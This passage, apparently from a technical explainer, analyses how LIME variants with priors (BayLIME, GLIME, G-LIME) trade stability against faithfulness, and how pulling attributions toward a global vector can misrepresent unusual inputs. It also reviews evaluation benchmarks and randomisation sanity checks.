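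The experiments used a ResNet-18 network and one ImageNet photograph from each of 100 classes. At widths of 0.25 and 0.5, with 2,048 samples, LIME's R² was almost zero, so the surrogate explained almost none of the variation in the network's outputs. For one photograph, the Jaccard index between the top features of two runs was below 0.4 even with 16,384 samples. Removing the ridge penalty made LIME only slightly more stable, because a regression with almost no weight on its data has no stable solution. Removing the proximity weights helped much more. At a width of 5, neither change made much difference.

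Tan and colleagues address this by moving the weights into the sampling. GLIME-Binomial draws copies with a probability proportional to their old weight, then counts each copy equally. It converges to the same attribution as LIME. The paper's main text and appendix give different bounds on the number of samples LIME needs, but both grow exponentially with the number of superpixels, unlike the bound for GLIME-Binomial. A second version, GLIME-Gauss, adds random noise to the input instead of switching patches off. The table gives the Jaccard index for the top 20 features across ten seeds. ALIME, an earlier method, weights samples by their distance in a neural network's internal representation.

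| Method | Width 0.25, 128 samples | Width 0.25, 1,024 samples | Width 5, 128 samples | Width 5, 1,024 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLIME-Binomial | 0.952 | 0.998 | 0.493 | 0.661 |
| GLIME-Gauss | 0.872 | 0.911 | 0.865 | 0.910 |
| ALIME | 0.618 | 0.803 | 0.489 | 0.640 |

Both versions of GLIME also had a higher R² than LIME. But the near-perfect stability of GLIME-Binomial at the narrow width calls for caution. According to the paper's formula, it switches off each superpixel with a probability of 1/(1 + e¹⁶), or about one in nine million. For a photograph with 50 superpixels, 1,024 samples would contain 0.006 switched-off superpixels on average. Nearly every run would therefore consist of identical copies of the original, and these runs would agree because they contain no evidence of how switching off superpixels affects the model's output. The reported stability index is slightly below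 1, so the code may have used a somewhat different distribution. The GLIME-Gauss figures do not have this problem.

Tan and colleagues did not test a global prior, but we can infer from their analysis that the scores would almost equal μ. With their settings, s is at most about 10⁻¹¹ in a run that contains no copy close to the original. If λ is 1, the weight on the penalty's target differs from 1 by about 10⁻¹¹. A patch with a true score of 0.35 and a global score of 0.02 would therefore get 0.02, to ten decimal places. Two photographs with the same predicted class and the same kinds of patch would get the same explanation, however the network processed each one.

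Adding the unaltered photograph to the samples, with its full weight of 1, would not help. An unpenalised intercept would absorb the model's output for it. Without an intercept, the fit would add the same amount to every score, which leaves the ranking of μ unchanged. GLIME-Binomial's sampling would not help at this width either if the surrogate has an intercept, because samples in which a patch is never off provide no information about its effect.

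Users can check for this before trusting a stable result. From the closed form, the matrix

λ(ZᵀWZ + λI)⁻¹

gives the change in each score when μ changes, with the columns of Z centred at their weighted means if the surrogate has an intercept. The average of its diagonal is the average weight on μ, and with uncorrelated features each diagonal entry is that feature's ω. The calculation uses only the perturbation samples and their weights, so a user can do it before running the model at all. If the average is 0.99, the user should widen the kernel or lower λ before spending any queries.

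## What have experiments shown about stability and faithfulness?

Zhao and colleagues tested BayLIME's faithfulness and its stability to the random seed and kernel width, but they used different kinds of prior for the stability and faithfulness tests. In the stability tests, μ was the average of LIME's attributions for inputs similar to the one being explained, so it worked like a global importance vector for a small neighbourhood. In the faithfulness tests, μ came from methods unrelated to LIME. The results therefore do not show whether using an average of attributions as the prior makes an explanation more faithful.

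| Test | Source of μ | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated runs | Average LIME attribution of similar inputs | Kendall's W, variation in ranks |
| Different kernel widths | Average LIME attribution of similar inputs | Change in attribution per change in width |
| Deletion and insertion | Grad-CAM heat map of the same image | Area under the probability curve |
| Planted triggers | Output of a backdoor detector | Overlap with the trigger, distance from it |

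### Agreement between repeated runs

In the first test, Zhao and colleagues took random records from the Boston house-price data and explained each one 200 times with each version of the method, at a range of sample sizes n. They used Kendall's W to measure how closely the feature rankings agreed across repetitions.

Repeated runs of LIME agreed poorly below about 200 samples and better as the number of samples grew. BayLIME with a non-informative prior, which has a mean of zero and a fitted strength, was indistinguishable from LIME. Runs agreed more with an informative prior, and more at λ = 200 than at λ = 20. Two settings with different precisions but the same ratio λ_B/α gave practically the same curve, as the closed form predicts.

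The gain was largest at small n, and the one-feature formula shows why. Suppose the perturbed values of a column have a variance of 1 and a typical sample has a weight of 0.5, so that s is half of n. The weight on μ is then:

| Samples (n) | Weight on μ at λ = 20 | Weight on μ at λ = 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.44 | 0.89 |
| 100 | 0.29 | 0.80 |
| 200 | 0.17 | 0.67 |
| 1,000 | 0.04 | 0.29 |

The scatter between runs falls by a percentage equal to the weight on μ. At λ = 20, it falls by 44% with 50 samples and by 4% with 1,000.

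One of the plots with λ = 20 shows the dip in agreement that the formula predicts around s = λ (n = 40 in the table's example). Zhao and colleagues suspect that the dip is also present in the other plots but hidden by noise and the scale of the axes.

They found the same patterns on photographs classified by Inception V3, and when they used their second index, which gives more weight to important features. The two indices can differ greatly, as in their worked example, where three runs rank four features and disagree only about which of two negligible features comes third. Kendall's W is 0.91, which looks like a noticeable disagreement, while the second index is 0.005 on a scale where 0 is perfect.

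### Agreement between kernel widths

Zhao and colleagues tested stability to the kernel width by comparing eight versions of LIME and BayLIME on 5,000 random pairs of widths from a plausible range. They kept n at 1,000 to limit sampling noise. LIME and non-informative BayLIME were about equally sensitive to the width, and every version with an informative prior was clearly less sensitive.

This result would follow directly from the formula if ω were the same at both widths. The attributions would be (1 − ω)b₁ + ωμ and (1 − ω)b₂ + ωμ, so they would differ by 1 − ω times the difference between the fresh estimates. But ω rises as the kernel narrows, because a narrower kernel lowers s. Suppose the fresh estimate for a recent default is 0.10 at both widths, μ is 0.40 and λ is 50. If s is 50 at the narrow width and 150 at the wide one, the attribution is 0.25 at the narrow width and 0.175 at the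 wide one, whereas LIME would give 0.10 at both. A global prior can therefore make an attribution more sensitive to the width when μ is far from the true score. Such a gap is less likely with Zhao and colleagues' priors, which came from similar inputs.

### A constant explanation is perfectly stable

Mixing a fixed vector into the attributions is almost guaranteed to make them more stable across random seeds, because the vector has no variance. Giving it a weight of ω multiplies the standard deviation of every score by 1 − ω, even if the vector's entries were chosen at random.

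Rankings also become more stable even when μ is wrong. Suppose a recent default truly adds 0.15 to an applicant's estimated risk and income adds 0.05, and that each estimate of these effects has a standard deviation of 0.08. LIME then ranks the default first in 81% of runs. The global scores in μ are 0.02 for the default and 0.20 for income. With a weight of 0.7 on μ, income comes first in 99.8% of runs, so the runs agree more often but rank the wrong feature first.

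The extreme case is a program that ignores the applicant and always returns μ. Its Kendall's W and Jaccard index are both 1, provided no scores are tied, and its scores do not change with the kernel width. It would also get a perfect score on measures that compare different inputs. For example, *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* measures "regularity" as the average cosine similarity between an input's attribution and those of its nearest neighbours in the data, which is 1 when every attribution is the same.

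Stability can even rank methods in the reverse order of their accuracy. In the earlier example with many samples, the noise variance was 0.0025 and the heterogeneity τ² was 0.01:

| Method | Variance between runs | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| LIME without a pull | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| Weight of 0.8 on μ | 0.0001 | 0.0065 |
| μ alone | 0 | 0.0100 |

Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a bad prior can make explanations "consistently and robustly bad". They argue that users can never be certain whether a prior is good, but that a prior is evidence and it is unwise to discard evidence without a sound reason. They advise taking priors from trustworthy sources. This is a reasonable defence of using priors in general, but it doesn't help a user judge a particular μ. The user also can't discover that μ is wrong by repeating the runs.

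### Deletion and insertion with a Grad-CAM prior

The first faithfulness test used the image networks InceptionV3, Xception and ResNet-50. For each sample size from 50 to 500, Zhao and colleagues explained 1,000 random ImageNet photographs and computed deletion and insertion scores. To build the prior, they averaged Grad-CAM's heat map over each superpixel and rescaled the averages to match the size of LIME's coefficients.

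BayLIME scored better than LIME and Kernel SHAP on both measures, and its lead over LIME shrank as the number of perturbation samples grew. Grad-CAM doesn't use perturbation samples, so its score is constant, and it beat BayLIME only when there were fewer samples than superpixels. Zhao and colleagues conclude that BayLIME is the most faithful of the four methods in what they consider the practical range, roughly 100 to 400 samples.

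When the sample size n was no larger than the number of superpixels, LIME and BayLIME kept only five features; otherwise they kept all of them. Part of the difference in results between small and large n may therefore come from the number of features ranked.

Zhao and colleagues suspect that Grad-CAM's poor results on ResNet-50 come from enlarging a 7 × 7 map to 224 × 224 pixels, which loses detail. BayLIME still did well on ResNet-50, which suggests a mediocre prior can help if it contains information the samples lack.

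Grad-CAM computes a new map for each photograph from the network's internals, so its μ contains evidence about that photograph that a global prior, averaged over other photographs, lacks. The deletion and insertion results therefore support combining two local methods but provide little evidence about regularising toward dataset-level importance.

The pull toward μ was probably also much weaker than in the stability tests. For InceptionV3, λ_B was 54.8 and the program fitted α. If the surrogate's typical error on the predicted probability was 0.2, α was 25 and λ was about 2, compared with λ values of 20 and 200 for the house prices. With 100 samples that each add 0.25 to s, the weight on μ would be about 8%. Even a pull that weak can matter when there are about as many superpixels as samples, because many attributions then fit the samples almost equally well and the pull toward μ can determine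 which one is chosen. But a good deletion score at that strength is not evidence that explanations remain faithful at λ = 200, where stability improved most.

### Planted triggers

The second faithfulness test had a known right answer, the trigger of a planted backdoor. Zhao and colleagues used two networks trained on photographs of German traffic signs, one with a backdoor planted by the BadNet method and the other with one planted by TrojanAttack.

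The prior came from NeuralCleanse, a tool for detecting backdoors. For each class, it reconstructs a small pattern that could act as a trigger and flags the class whose pattern is unusually small. Because the reconstruction is deliberately minimal, Zhao and colleagues blurred it into a heat map that also gives some importance to nearby pixels. They set λ_B to the number of classes. LIME and BayLIME used the same number of samples, and each highlighted as many pixels as the true trigger contains.

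The table gives averages over 500 attacked images. Overlap is intersection over union. Distance is the average gap between the highlighted squares and the nearest part of the trigger, as a share of the image's diagonal.

| Backdoor | Measure | Detector alone | LIME | BayLIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | Overlap (higher is better) | 0.000 | 0.385 | 0.406 |
| TrojanAttack | Overlap (higher is better) | 0.150 | 0.599 | 0.637 |
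| BadNet | Distance (lower is better) | 0.121 | 0.212 | 0.178 |
| TrojanAttack | Distance (lower is better) | 0.011 | 0.072 | 0.049 |

BayLIME had the best overlap for both backdoors, but the gains are modest. If two regions of equal size have an overlap of o, each shares 2o/(1 + o) of its area with the other, so the highlighted share of the trigger rose from about 56% to 58% for BadNet and from 75% to 78% for TrojanAttack. Zhao and colleagues give no measure of spread across the 500 images, so it is hard to tell how much of a gap of 0.02 is due to chance.

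For BadNet, the detector's reconstruction did not overlap the trigger at all, but it still improved the explanation. The reconstruction was close to the trigger, and the blurring gave BayLIME approximate information about the trigger's location.

The detector alone did best on distance, ahead of BayLIME, but this measure favours small highlights. A single highlighted pixel inside the trigger would have a distance of zero even if the rest of the trigger were not highlighted. The detector searches for the smallest pattern it can find, so it has an advantage on distance and a disadvantage on overlap.

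Of the two faithfulness tests, this one is closer to regularising toward a global vector. NeuralCleanse examines the whole model rather than one image, and the features are squares in fixed positions, so every attacked image has the same target apart from its scale. But the cause of the wrong label is also the same in every attacked image, so the heterogeneity τ² is close to zero, which is the most favourable case for a shared target. The bank's applicants differ much more in the reasons for their scores.

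### G-LIME's results

G-LIME uses an average of attributions as its prior. Li and colleagues report that it gave more stable, consistent and accurate results than LIME in experiments on real-world tasks.

The first two of these gains are expected from the arithmetic for almost any fixed prior. The claim of greater accuracy is more important, because a constant vector would not automatically achieve it. But G-LIME adds a sparsity penalty and a ranking by order of entry as well as the global prior, and any of the three could improve a faithfulness score. Outperforming LIME would not show which of them was responsible. Running G-LIME with μ set to zero and the other parts unchanged would show how much the global prior contributes.

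### What a fair test needs

Comparing LIME with a pulled version that uses the same number of samples per explanation is unfair to LIME, because the attributions behind μ also took queries. In the InterpretDL tutorial, the reference set takes 6 million runs of the network, or 600 runs per photograph if a user explains 10,000 photographs with the resulting vector. G-LIME with 500 samples should then be compared with LIME with 1,100. The extra samples multiply LIME's variance by 0.45. The pull reduces variance by the same factor when the weight on μ is about a third, and a weaker pull leaves more noise than LIME has with the same total number of runs.

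A fair test also needs several controls:

| Method | What the comparison would show |
|---|---|
| LIME with the same total number of queries | Whether borrowing is better than sampling more |
| μ alone | Whether the samples for the new input add anything |
| The same pull toward zero | How much of the gain comes from shrinkage as such |
| The same pull toward a shuffled μ | How much depends on which feature has which score |

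Pulling toward zero is not a sufficient control for Kendall's W. If the features are uncorrelated and have similar values of s, it shrinks all scores by about the same factor and leaves their order unchanged. A shuffled μ can serve as a further control because, like the real μ, it gives each feature a fixed advantage or disadvantage. If W rises as much with the shuffled μ as with the real one, the rise is not evidence that μ contains useful information. Langseth and colleagues used shuffled targets in this way for ordinary regression.

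Stability tests should recompute μ in each repeated run. Suppose two auditors each compute μ by averaging the attributions of their own random sample of 20 applicants, then explain the same new case. With v = 0.04, τ² = 0.01 and a weight of 0.8 on μ, the sampling used to explain the new case contributes a variance of 0.2² × 0.04 = 0.0016. The difference between the auditors' values of μ adds 0.8² × (0.04 + 0.01)/20 = 0.0016. Reusing one stored μ would therefore leave out half of the variance.

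The test could measure error against LIME scores computed with a very large number of samples, on inputs not used to build μ. Scores from 50,000 samples per input would have about a hundredth of the variance of scores from 500. For 200 photographs, this would take 10 million model runs, or about 20 hours at the tutorial's speed. The squared distance from these reference scores includes both the remaining noise and the bias that the pull toward μ adds, and it would reveal an explanation that is the same for every input. At very narrow kernel widths, however, the reference scores may themselves be unstable because of the small sample weights that Tan and colleagues describe.

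Another common measure of fidelity is R², the share of the variation in the model's outputs that the surrogate reproduces. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* uses this measure. Computing R² on the samples used for fitting is unfair to a surrogate pulled toward dataset-level importance, because the unpenalised surrogate has the lowest weighted error on those samples by construction, so any pull looks harmful. On fresh samples, a pull can improve R² if it removes more noise than it adds bias.

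### Later comparisons

Few later studies meet these requirements. Knab and colleagues classified more than 40 LIME variants in a 2025 survey but did not re-run them. They listed BayLIME as addressing stability and fidelity, and G-LIME as addressing only stability. They found no code for about half of the methods, and they found that many papers compared their method only with standard LIME. Broader comparisons often included S-LIME or BayLIME because code for both is available.

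A comparison that includes BayLIME does not necessarily test its main idea. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, for example, used only the zero-centred default. No published independent test appears to set μ to an average of attributions and also compare against the global vector alone.

*ITL-LIME* (Raza, Wang and colleagues, 2025) borrows records from a larger related dataset when the user has little relevant data, such as a small hospital dataset. The method divides the larger dataset into clusters and picks the one whose central record has the same label as the case being explained and is closest to it. It combines that cluster's records with the case's nearest neighbours in the small dataset, runs the model on all of these real records, and fits a weighted linear surrogate to the outputs.

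Unlike G-LIME, which borrows scores, ITL-LIME borrows inputs and gets their outputs from the model being explained. Those outputs are direct evidence about the model, although some of the records may be far from the case. Raza and colleagues report large improvements in stability and fidelity over LIME when data are scarce. The gain in stability again follows partly from the design. Once the clusters are fixed, every run selects the same records, and the main remaining source of randomness is the neural network that computes their weights. A fixed set of samples reduces the variation between runs much as a fixed μ does, whether or not the samples represent the case well.

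### Benchmarks with known answers

Several benchmarks use models or data with known correct attributions, so they don't rely on LIME as the standard. But some of these benchmarks would favour a global prior.

*OpenXAI* (2022) compares six attribution methods and a random baseline on the first 1,000 test inputs of each dataset. For logistic regression, it checks how closely each attribution matches the correct one, which comes from the regression's coefficients. LIME often came close to the best methods, which use gradients. But a logistic regression has the same coefficients for every input, so its heterogeneity is zero. Pulling attributions toward a good average can then only help, and returning that average for every input would be the best strategy. Comparison with the random baseline reveals methods that ignore the model, but not those that ignore the input. Zokaitytė's comparisons with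 regression coefficients are limited in the same way when used to judge local attributions, although they suit her purpose of testing global vectors.

*XAI-Units* (2025) uses mean squared error as its default measure wherever it can determine the correct attribution, which it derives by replacing inputs with a reference value, usually zero. Squared error depends on the sign and size of each score as well as the ranking, so it would detect errors caused by regularising toward a target made of absolute scores. The software also accepts user-supplied methods, so researchers could add BayLIME or G-LIME.

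A newer benchmark deals directly with the difference between global and local answers. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, point out that most earlier benchmarks for tabular data define importance once for the whole dataset. They instead compute a correct answer for each input, using synthetic images, tables and time series from which they can remove a component cleanly. The importance of component j is

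gⱼ = f(x) − f(x without component j)

where f is the model's output. Because gⱼ can differ from one input to the next, a constant explanation would no longer be the ideal answer. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues tested nine widely used methods and found significant limitations in them.

They also criticise an earlier benchmark for assuming that LIME's explanations are correct. A long-run LIME reference has the same weakness, since it shows whether a pull brings the scores closer to LIME's long-run scores but not whether those are correct. Their own definition of importance has a different limitation, because it removes one component at a time. Suppose a network recognises a wolf whenever at least one ear is visible. Removing either ear alone changes nothing, so both ears have an importance of zero. LIME hides each ear in half of its copies of the image. If all copies count equally, the output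 averages 1 when the first ear is visible and 0.5 when it is hidden, so each ear gets a score of 0.5. A method that reproduced LIME's long-run scores perfectly would therefore have an error of 0.5 on each ear on this benchmark, and a pull toward zero would appear to make it more faithful.

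## When does the global vector mislead about an individual case?

Suppose a model relies entirely on feature A for 95% of inputs and entirely on feature B for the rest, so that μ = (0.95, 0.05). One of the rare inputs has a true attribution of (0, 1). Even if the samples for this input give exactly the right scores, a weight of 0.6 on μ turns them into

0.4 × (0, 1) + 0.6 × (0.95, 0.05) = (0.57, 0.43)

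The explanation now ranks A first, although A had no effect on the prediction. Any weight above about 0.53 reverses the ranking. For an ordinary input, with a true attribution of (1, 0), the same pull gives (0.97, 0.03), which is nearly correct.

A careful user could well choose a weight of 0.6. Each score in this example has a heterogeneity τ² of 0.0475, so a weight of 0.6 minimises the average error if the noise variance v is about 0.07. At that noise level, with independent normal errors, LIME correctly ranks B first for the rare input in more than 99% of runs without the pull, but in only 18% with it. The weight that minimises the average error therefore usually gives the wrong ranking for one input in twenty.

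In *Global Explanations of Neural Networks*, Ibrahim, Louie and colleagues (2019) created a dataset in which feature A alone indicated the class for about three-quarters of the records and feature B alone for the rest. They trained a small network and ran LIME on 2,000 test records. The attributions to A and B formed two groups, with 1,436 records around (0.94, 0.06) and 564 around (0.13, 0.87). Their average is roughly (0.71, 0.29), which describes neither group. Blending each record's attributions with this average, at a weight above about 0.64 on the average, would reverse the feature ranking for the smaller group, which has more than a quarter of the records.

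### Who is at risk

Regularising toward the global vector distorts an explanation most when the prediction depends on something uncommon. For example, a loan applicant may have a recent default, or a patient may have a rare disease and test results that the model treats differently from those of most patients.

The global vector may also mislead about inputs on which the model fails, depending on the cause of the failure. The wolf classifier described earlier relied on snow in general, so a vector for the class "wolf" would give snow a high score. Pulling the attribution toward that vector would support the correct explanation of why the model called a husky a wolf. But if a network makes a mistake because of a watermark that appears in one photograph in a thousand, the global vector gives the watermark almost no importance. A weight of 0.6 on that vector then reduces the watermark's score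 for the photograph from 0.90 to about 0.36, and a developer looking for the cause of the mistake could overlook it.

The pull also makes explanations for one group depend on how the model treats other groups. Gajewski, Morzy and colleagues (*VARSHAP*, 2025) demonstrate this problem in SHAP, which replaces missing features with values from the whole dataset. They simulated 1,000 patients in group A and 5,000 each in groups B and C. In one version of the data, the outcome was X₁ + 0.2X₂ for everyone. In the other, only group C had a different formula. For a patient at the centre of group A, SHAP's score for X₂ went from positive in the first version to negative in the second, although the model behaved the same way near that patient. The sign also changed when they applied SHAP directly to the formulas instead of a trained network, so training error was not the cause.

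LIME's scores for this patient were more consistent, but adding a global prior would weaken that advantage. If the reference set reflected group sizes, group C would supply 45% of μ and group A only 9%. If group C's mean score for X₂ then fell by 0.20, the X₂ entry of μ would fall by 0.09. With a weight of 0.6 on μ, the group A patient's X₂ score would fall by about 0.05.

### The error for a single input

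The formula for the best weight averages the error over all inputs. For one input whose true score is at a distance d from μ, the expected squared error is

ω²d² + (1 − ω)²v

Without a pull it is v, so the pull helps only while

d² < v(2 − ω)/ω

Suppose the unregularised estimate of a feature's attribution is unbiased with variance v = 0.04, and regularisation averages it with the feature's global value, giving the global value a weight of ω = 0.8. Regularisation then increases the expected squared error if the distance d between the feature's true attribution for this input and its global value exceeds about 0.245. At d = 0.5, the error is about 0.16, four times that of the unregularised estimate.

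| Distance d from μ | Error with no pull | Error with a weight of 0.2 | Error with a weight of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.040 | 0.026 | 0.002 |
| 0.1 | 0.040 | 0.026 | 0.008 |
| 0.25 | 0.040 | 0.028 | 0.042 |
| 0.5 | 0.040 | 0.036 | 0.162 |
| 1 | 0.040 | 0.066 | 0.642 |

A weak pull misses much of the possible gain for typical inputs but harms unusual ones far less. If d is less than the standard deviation of the noise (0.2 here), every weight helps, including a weight of 1.

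The heterogeneity τ² does not determine how many inputs the pull harms, or how badly. Two datasets can differ in both even if each has τ² = 0.01 and a best average weight of 0.8. In the first, the true scores are normally distributed around μ, and about 1.4% of inputs lie beyond the limit of 0.245, most of them only slightly. In the second, 96% of inputs have a true score of exactly μ, 2% are 0.5 above it and 2% are 0.5 below it. Both datasets have an average error of 0.008 with the pull, but in the second, the 4% of inputs away from μ have an error of 0.16.

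### When the average describes nobody

Interactions between features can put every input's attribution far from μ. Suppose existing debt raises the estimated risk by 0.30 for applicants without a steady job, but lowers it by 0.30 for those with one, because for them debt counts as a sign that other lenders trust them. If the two groups are equally large, the signed mean is zero and every applicant's score is 0.30 away from it. Giving μ a weight of 0.6 shrinks the scores to 0.12 and −0.12. If μ is instead the mean absolute value, 0.30, applicants with a steady job get a score of 0.06, which has the wrong sign.

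Separate vectors for the two groups would help, which is the idea behind regional methods. Adding more applicants to the reference set would not help, because the average is already exact.

Even here, shrinking toward the signed mean can reduce the average error. With v = 0.04 and τ² = 0.09, the best weight on the mean is about 0.31, which lowers the error from 0.04 to 0.028. Since μ is zero, this is the same shrinkage toward zero that ridge regression applies. A lower average error is therefore not evidence that μ is informative about any individual.

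LIME can also obscure the interaction before any averaging across applicants. When it computes one applicant's score for debt, it also changes the job status in some of the copies. If half the copies have each status and all copies count equally, the two effects cancel and every applicant gets a long-run debt score of zero, which agrees with μ but is wrong for all of them. If copies with the original status have three-quarters of the total weight, an applicant without a steady job gets a debt score of 0.15 instead of 0.30.

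### Is an average of LIME runs independent evidence?

Zhao and colleagues concede that a bad prior can make explanations "consistently and robustly bad", but argue that a prior is "simply a piece of evidence" that a user should set aside only if there is proof that it is untrustworthy. They also consider it cheating to choose a prior because its explanations look good to people.

This reply is reasonable for a prior from a backdoor detector or from Grad-CAM, neither of which uses LIME's perturbation samples. It is weaker for an average of earlier LIME explanations. The average helps against sampling noise, because the noise in the earlier runs is independent of the noise in the new one, but it repeats any error that LIME makes every time.

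Suppose LIME's long-run score for a feature is too high by the same amount, a, for every input. The fresh estimate then averages β + a, and μ is β̄ + a, where β̄ is the mean of the true scores. The penalised score averages

(1 − ω)(β + a) + ω(β̄ + a) = (1 − ω)β + ωβ̄ + a

Pulling attributions toward the global vector leaves the whole error a in place, whatever the weight. If a varied between inputs and averaged to zero, the pull would reduce it. The effect on LIME's errors therefore depends on whether they have a common pattern.

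Several experiments suggest that LIME tends to overstate features that matter globally. In *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability*, Laugel, Renard and colleagues (2018) applied LIME to a random forest trained on two interlocking crescents of points. At three distant points, the forest's decision boundary had clearly different slopes, but LIME's linear approximations had similar slopes. They attribute this to LIME's sampling, which covered the whole dataset and relied on the proximity weights to make the fit local.

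They then used AUC (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) to measure how well LIME's surrogates reproduced the model's classifications very close to each input. On a credit dataset, LIME scored 0.67 with its default kernel and 0.70 with a narrower one. Their own method, which samples around the nearest point where the classification changes, scored 0.85 and also did better on the other four datasets. The measure favours surrogates that locate this nearby boundary, as their method was designed to do, but LIME's low score on the credit data is still a concern for the bank.

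Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, found the same tendency in data with known local rules. A decision tree used three of eight features to divide the data into six regions, and in each region three features determined the label. They trained a random forest on the data and ran LIME 100 times on one point from each region. LIME mostly selected the three features that divided the data, and in three of the regions these obscured the features that mattered locally. When they made the sampling range ten times smaller in one of those three regions, LIME detected the local features. The known rules describe the data rather than the forest, which could have learned something else, but LIME's result with the smaller range indicates that the forest had learned at least some of the local pattern. *Regional Explanations* (2026) also reports that LIME and local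 Shapley values struggle to detect the locally important variables of a model that follows different rules in different regions.

A global prior pushes the scores in the same direction as this error. Suppose LIME's long-run attributions are already a blend of 70% of an input's true scores and 30% of the dataset average. In the example with features A and B, the average of these attributions is still (0.95, 0.05), so μ is correct. But the rare input now has a long-run LIME attribution of (0.285, 0.715) instead of (0, 1), and a weight on μ above 0.32 reverses its ranking.

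The blend also makes inputs look more alike than they are. A user who estimated τ² from repeated LIME runs would get 0.023 instead of 0.0475. With v = 0.04, the formula for the best average weight would then give 0.63 instead of 0.46, enough to reverse the ranking.

Other errors are unrelated to global importance. Gajewski and colleagues explained the function |X₁ + X₂| near the point where it changes direction, and LIME gave a substantial score to a third feature that was not in the function. The error that remained at 100,000 samples in *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* is another example. μ could correct such errors only if it came from a method that does not share them.

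### Checks that need few or no extra queries

The simplest check is to show the attribution both with and without the prior. The user can compute both from the same samples without running the model again. For the rare input, the attribution is (0, 1) without the prior and (0.57, 0.43) with it, and the change in ranking shows the reader that the conclusion depends on the prior. The version without the prior should come with its standard error, because noise can also change the ranking.

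Users should also report μ and the weight ω. If the features are uncorrelated, a reader can then undo the pull:

b = (β̂ − ωμ)/(1 − ω)

For the rare input, this gives (0.57 − 0.57)/0.4 = 0 for A and (0.43 − 0.03)/0.4 = 1 for B. The report should also name the method used to compute μ. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that attributions are meaningful only relative to the assumptions that define them, and propose a ten-item checklist for reporting those assumptions. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Computing μ with a different method might therefore rank the features differently.

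The distance between the fresh estimate and μ can identify inputs that the pull is likely to harm. The squared gap (b − μ)² averages d² + v, so combining this with the limit on d² gives a simple rule: flag the input if

(b − μ)² > 2v/ω

With v = 0.04 and ω = 0.8, the rule flags gaps above 0.32. It is unreliable for a single feature, because it flags about 82% of inputs with d = 0.5 but also about 11% of those with d = 0. Averaging the squared gaps over many features makes the rule more reliable if the input differs from μ on many of them.

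In the earlier dataset where 4% of inputs were 0.5 away from μ, the rule would flag about 14% of all inputs. Explaining the flagged inputs without the prior, with four times as many samples each, would increase total queries by about 43%. The flagged inputs would then have an expected error of about 0.01, compared with 0.16 for the truly unusual ones if they were pulled toward μ.

This rule cannot detect errors that the fresh estimate and μ share, because both come from LIME. In the debt example, if every applicant had a long-run score of zero, all those scores would be wrong, but the rule would flag applicants only because of sampling noise.

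### Randomising the model's weights

Another check is whether an explanation changes when the model does. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced a network's learned weights with random ones and explained the same inputs again. An explanation that stays the same cannot depend on what the network has learned. In one version, they worked down from the output layer until the whole network was random. In another, they randomised one layer at a time.

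Grad-CAM and plain gradients passed the randomisation test. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, produced almost the same maps for random networks as for trained ones. These maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no model. For some other methods, an outline of the bird in the photograph remained visible after much of the network had been randomised, although the signs of the scores had changed. Someone judging the maps by eye, or comparing only absolute values, would therefore have missed the change.

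For an attribution with a global prior, the result depends on whether the user recomputes μ for the random model. If the user keeps the stored μ, the test can show how much of an explanation comes from the prior. Suppose the random model hardly responds to A or B, so that both fresh estimates are close to zero. With a weight of 0.6, the scores become:

| Input | Trained model | Random model, same μ |
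|---|---|---|
| Ordinary input | (0.97, 0.03) | (0.57, 0.03) |
| Rare input | (0.57, 0.43) | (0.57, 0.03) |

For the rare input, A's score does not change, because all of it came from the global vector μ. If the user recomputes μ, even a program that ignores the input and always returns μ will pass the test, because μ now describes a different model. Passing the test with a recomputed μ is therefore no evidence that an explanation fits the individual case.

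Later work has found problems with using the test to rank methods. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, proved that pure noise scores very well when maps are compared using a common similarity measure, because two random maps have little in common. They also found that randomising only the upper layers leaves much of a network's behaviour intact, so a faithful explanation should stay partly the same. Guided Backpropagation did poorly when they randomised the weights, but clearly outperformed several gradient methods when they covered parts of the image and measured the change in output. *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations, and How to Tackle it* (2023) also warns that a partly randomised model may still make meaningful predictions, so an unchanged explanation is not necessarily at fault. *Revisiting Sanity Checks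 for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that results also depend on the task, and Guided Backpropagation passed its modified test on specially designed tasks.

LIME with few samples would look sensitive to the model because any two of its runs differ, and a version pulled toward the global vector would look less sensitive partly because it is less noisy. A test of sensitivity should therefore count only changes larger than the difference between two runs on the trained model.

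Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, propose two repairs. One averages the explanations of 50 slightly altered copies of the input before comparing them. The other avoids similarity measures by randomising the whole network and measuring how much more complex the explanation becomes. However, *How a Model's Architecture and Performance Influences Explainability* (2026) found that Grad-CAM's scores on the original test and both repaired versions were zero or very small for every network, and concluded that none of the three is suitable for evaluating Grad-CAM.

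Researchers still use the test, but some treat it as one diagnostic among several. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) does this and acknowledges the test's shortcomings. One method it examines gave nearly identical maps after the last three layers of a network were randomised, apparently because changes to those layers had little effect on how the method distributes importance.

*GNN-VIEW* (2026), a study of graph-based models of the Earth system, uses a test design that suits attributions with a global prior. It randomises all the weights at once, repeats this with five seeds, and compares the random models' explanations with the trained model's and with one another. It also runs the test separately on 50 random predictions and on the 50 with the highest error. With a stored μ, explanations of different random models would resemble one another because they share the prior. If the trained model's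 explanation resembled them just as closely, the new samples would have contributed almost nothing. A bank's decision-tree model has no weights to randomise, but the bank could use another test by Adebayo and colleagues, which shuffles the training labels and retrains the model.

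## Must explanations share one global vector?

In the example with features A and B, the pull toward μ harms the rare inputs because 95% of the inputs behind μ are of the other kind. But shrinkage doesn't require a single vector. The target can be any function m(x) of the input x:

β̂ = (1 − ω)b + ωm(x)

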